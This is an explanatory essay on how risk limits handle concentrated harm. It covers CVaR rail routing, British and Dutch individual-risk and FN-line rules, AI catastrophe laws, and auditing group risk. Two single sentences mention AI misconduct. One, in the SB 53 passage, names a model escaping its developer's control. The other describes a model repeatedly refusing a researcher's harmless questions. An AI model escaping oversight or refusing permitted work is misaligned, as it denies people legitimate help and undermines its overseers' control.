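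Rail shipments of hazardous materials pose risks around the yards where wagons wait, as well as along the tracks. Hosseini and Verma (2021), in *Equitable routing of rail hazardous materials shipments using CVaR methodology*, minimised CVaR while promoting equity among both tracks and yards. They found that rerouting can achieve risk equity, and that the number of reroutings and the resulting CVaR depended on how the operator designed its train services and on the trade-off between yard risk and track risk. A safer track may lead through a busier yard, so a limit that covered only the tracks could shift risk onto people who live beside the yard.

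Liu, Sun and Li (2025), in *Route Optimization of Hazardous Materials Railway Transportation Based on Conditional Value-at-Risk*, object that planners of a large network have no good way to choose a threshold for each track and yard. They add a penalty to CVaR instead. With R_e for the risk on segment e of a route and R̄ for a reference average, the penalty is:

(1/(1 − α)) · Σ max(R_e − R̄, 0)

They applied it to a simplified railway network in the Yangtze River Delta, with 24 yards, 32 tracks and 29 pairs of places. In their detailed example, a train carries 37 containers between two of the yards, and α is 0.9999999.

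| | Minimise CVaR | Minimise CVaR plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of route | 303 km | 709 km |
| CVaR | 112,363 | 119,988 |
| CVaR plus penalty | 170,387 | 135,203 |

The fairer route raises CVaR by 6.8 per cent, but it is more than twice as long. Accident probability in the model is proportional to distance along the tracks, so an accident is also about 2.3 times as likely. This increase has little effect on CVaR because most of the extra accidents would fall outside the tail. At two of the higher confidence levels that Liu, Sun and Li tried, both objectives led to the long route, so the penalty made no difference.

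The penalty compares segments of track, which is a poor substitute for comparing people. If a mapmaker splits a dangerous segment into two equal parts, each part has half the risk and the penalty can fall, although the people beside the line are no safer. The zones around Albany have a similar weakness. A cap on the risk at each home would avoid these problems, but the planner would have to add up the risk from every train and truck that passes each home.

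### British and Dutch safety limits

British safety rules have long combined a limit on the risk to each person with a limit on large accidents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, set out both in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An activity that benefits society should expose no member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable, and between these levels a company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

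The other limit covers accidents at a single major industrial site. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the risks from industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

Engineers extend such a point into an FN line. They plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and require the curve to stay below a line C(N):

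F(N) ≤ C(N) = k / N^a for every N

This is a chance constraint for every possible death toll at once. A larger exponent a means more aversion to catastrophe. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn by the regulator, assumed an exponent of 1. The point for 50 deaths then gives k = 0.01, so an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years.

To see what the combination does, suppose plans A and B are two layouts for a chemical plant, harm means death, and every probability is a thousandth of its earlier value.

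| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident | 1,000 | 50 |
| Yearly frequency | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Highest frequency the FN line allows | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Highest individual risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Limit on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both layouts just satisfy the FN line, and only the limit on individual risk rules out B. HSE found that its individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and a hazard that puts anyone at such high risk usually causes public concern first. The limits can still be useful for an automated planner, because public concern may have stopped British companies from proposing layouts like B, but it has no effect on an optimiser unless someone writes it into the objective.

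The withdrawn guidance went further by mentioning groups. It accepted good practice as sufficient if the risk of large accidents was broadly acceptable and "no group, or individual" faced a relatively high risk that the company could reasonably reduce. It also told inspectors to rely on expected deaths rather than a measure that gives large accidents extra weight, because research had questioned that weighting.

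Dutch rules limit individual risk more strictly than group risk. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide from a national platform of safety experts, explains that a home may not stand where the risk of death from an accident with dangerous substances exceeds one in a million a year. The calculation assumes that a person stays at that spot day and night, outdoors and unprotected. The FN line for group risk was a guide value, which municipalities had some freedom to exceed.

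For factories, that guide value allowed ten deaths once in 100,000 years and a hundred deaths once in ten million years, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Under it, layout A has 10,000 times the permitted frequency and layout B has 500 times. The ranking reverses under the Dutch limit on individual risk, where A is at ten times the limit and B at 200 times. Without the individual limit, a planner following the guide value would have a strong reason to move towards B.

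A new planning law took effect in the Netherlands on 1 January 2024. It no longer prescribes the FN curve, but authorities must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet from the Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, a fire-service centre of expertise. Authorities now mostly work with "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. According to LPVL, the law dropped the FN curve because officials and residents found it hard to relate to. Some authorities still use the curve, and Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) requires a calculation where a new development might exceed it.

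The individual limit stayed binding, and the law added a category of very vulnerable buildings, such as hospitals and primary schools, whose users can't get themselves to safety. Authorities may also designate a risk area where hazardous businesses cluster. They don't have to consider group risk inside it, but the limit of one in a million applies at its boundary, and they can keep homes out. Concentrating hazards like this is much easier to defend than plan B if nobody lives there.

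### Why FN lines can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that FN lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. Their complaint about consistency concerns what happens when an assessor combines two hazards. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, summarise the argument with a worked example. They score a system by how close it comes to its line at the worst point:

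v = max over n of F(n)/C(n)

A score of 1 means that the system is just tolerable. If the line is C(n) = 1/n, a system that has an accident every 10 years on average, killing 10 people each time, scores 0.1 × 10 = 1. A system that has an accident every 100 years on average, killing 100 people each time, also scores 0.01 × 100 = 1.

If an assessor treats the two as one larger system, the permitted frequencies add up to 2/n. The combined frequency of accidents that kill at least ten people is 0.11, so the score at ten deaths is 0.11 × 10/2 = 0.55. The score at 100 deaths is 0.5. The pair now appears to be well below the limit, although neither system has changed. This happens because the systems reach their individual limits at different death tolls, and the score depends only on the worst point.

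An assessor who kept the original line for the combined system would get a score of 1.1 and reject it. So a company could pass or fail depending on whether a regulator counts its plants as one system or two. HSE defines all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity, which settles individual cases but doesn't remove the inconsistency.

Evans and Verlander would replace FN lines with a rule that minimises expected disutility. The planner gives each death toll a badness score, which may rise faster than the number of deaths, and averages the scores. These averages add up properly when hazards combine. But the rule wouldn't help the village. If badness is proportional to deaths, plans A and B have the same average, and if it rises faster, B has the lower one. The objection is a good reason to replace the line for large accidents, but not to drop the separate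 limit on individual risk.

### AI laws that count harm in one incident

Several AI laws define catastrophe by the size of a single event, much as an FN line does. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. As signed, it defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people.

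Under the numerical part of California's definition, plan A's great flood is large enough to count as a catastrophe, but plan B's diversions never count, however many times the gates open, because each harms exactly 50 people. A developer who measured only catastrophic risk would therefore record a move from A to B as a complete success. The law doesn't require developers to minimise catastrophic risk, and it requires them to report some smaller events, including a loss of control that injures anyone. Still, a company may well base its internal targets on the legal definition.

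The usual reply is that other law covers smaller harms. An injured person can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and discrimination law applies to employers who use software to reject applicants. Another California law, SB 243 of October 2025, lets people sue if they are injured because a companion chatbot's operator violated the law's safety rules. Legislators also have a reason to keep the catastrophe law narrow, since courts can handle a single injury but cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible.

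This division of labour is reasonable for harms that someone can see and trace to a cause. It works less well for a slightly higher risk spread over many encounters, or for a researcher whose harmless questions a model keeps refusing, because neither is likely to produce a winnable lawsuit. The two bodies of law also leave a gap, since a developer can satisfy the catastrophe law without checking whether its safeguards moved harm onto a small group. British rules cover that gap for industrial sites by setting both limits for the same activity.

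A lower reporting threshold would catch more individual cases. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, counts one person's death or serious harm to one person's health as a serious incident. But reporting incidents one at a time doesn't show that harm is concentrated on a small group unless someone also records who the victims were.

### Checking the limits

A cap on individual risk is hard to audit because nobody can observe an individual's risk directly. The Dutch rule avoids this problem by using an imaginary person outdoors, whose risk an engineer can calculate for any point on a map. An auditor of a language model has no such map and has to compare groups of users instead, and the choice of groups can determine the result.

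An average over the whole population can be badly misleading. HSE calculated that gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the level it regards as broadly acceptable. But incidents kept occurring in homes where landlords had skipped simple safety checks, and the tenants were often young. An audit of gas safety by region or income could have missed this group, because the common factor was the landlords' negligence.

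The tail objective can help an auditor decide where to look first, because it gives little weight to harm outside the worst scenarios. The auditor can divide each group's tail contribution by its individual risk and begin with the groups that have the lowest ratios. When the chemical works accounted for the whole tail, the village's ratio was zero, so the auditor would have started there.

Groups also overlap, so a cap on each group's average risk can miss a high risk to people who belong to two groups. Suppose a fifth of the town's residents are over 70, including ten villagers, and those ten each have a risk of 0.2 while everyone else has none. The average risk is 0.04 among villagers and 0.01 among people over 70, so both averages are below a cap of 0.05. Only a check on villagers over 70 would find the problem. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering in 2018,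 because a system can look fair for every listed characteristic and still treat people with a certain combination of them badly.

Checking every combination quickly leads to tiny samples. When people are harmed together, the effective sample is even smaller than the number of people, because a year in which the river floods 50 villagers counts as one observation. Suppose an auditor has ten years of records and wants to know whether the village's annual flood risk exceeds a cap of 0.05. If the risk were exactly 0.05, two or more floods in ten years would still be too likely for the auditor to conclude, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that the cap had been exceeded. The auditor therefore needs at least three floods. If the true risk is 0.2, as in plan B, there is only a 32 per cent chance of three or more floods in ten years, and an 11 per cent chance of none.

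Testing many groups at once also creates false alarms. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations. If every combination were exactly at its permitted risk, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the auditor could expect about 51 false alarms. Dividing that 5 per cent equally among the tests keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but the auditor then needs about 3.6 times as much data on each group to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a given violation.

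That correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results tend to rise and fall together. In 2023 John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès published a method that repeatedly resamples the audit data to estimate how the errors move together, and gives bounds that hold for all the groups at once. A simpler approach is to search for suspicious groups in one half of the data and test only those groups in the other half, although this leaves less data for the test.

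In 2023, Lucas Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed a test that needs less data because it uses CVaR over groups. Finding the single worst gap in performance takes an amount of data roughly proportional to the number of groups. They instead test the average gap among the worst-treated share of groups, and prove that the data needed then grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups.

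The saving comes from accepting that a few groups may fare worse than the average shows. A village of 50 could easily be one of these groups, so an auditor with particular reason to worry about it should test it separately.
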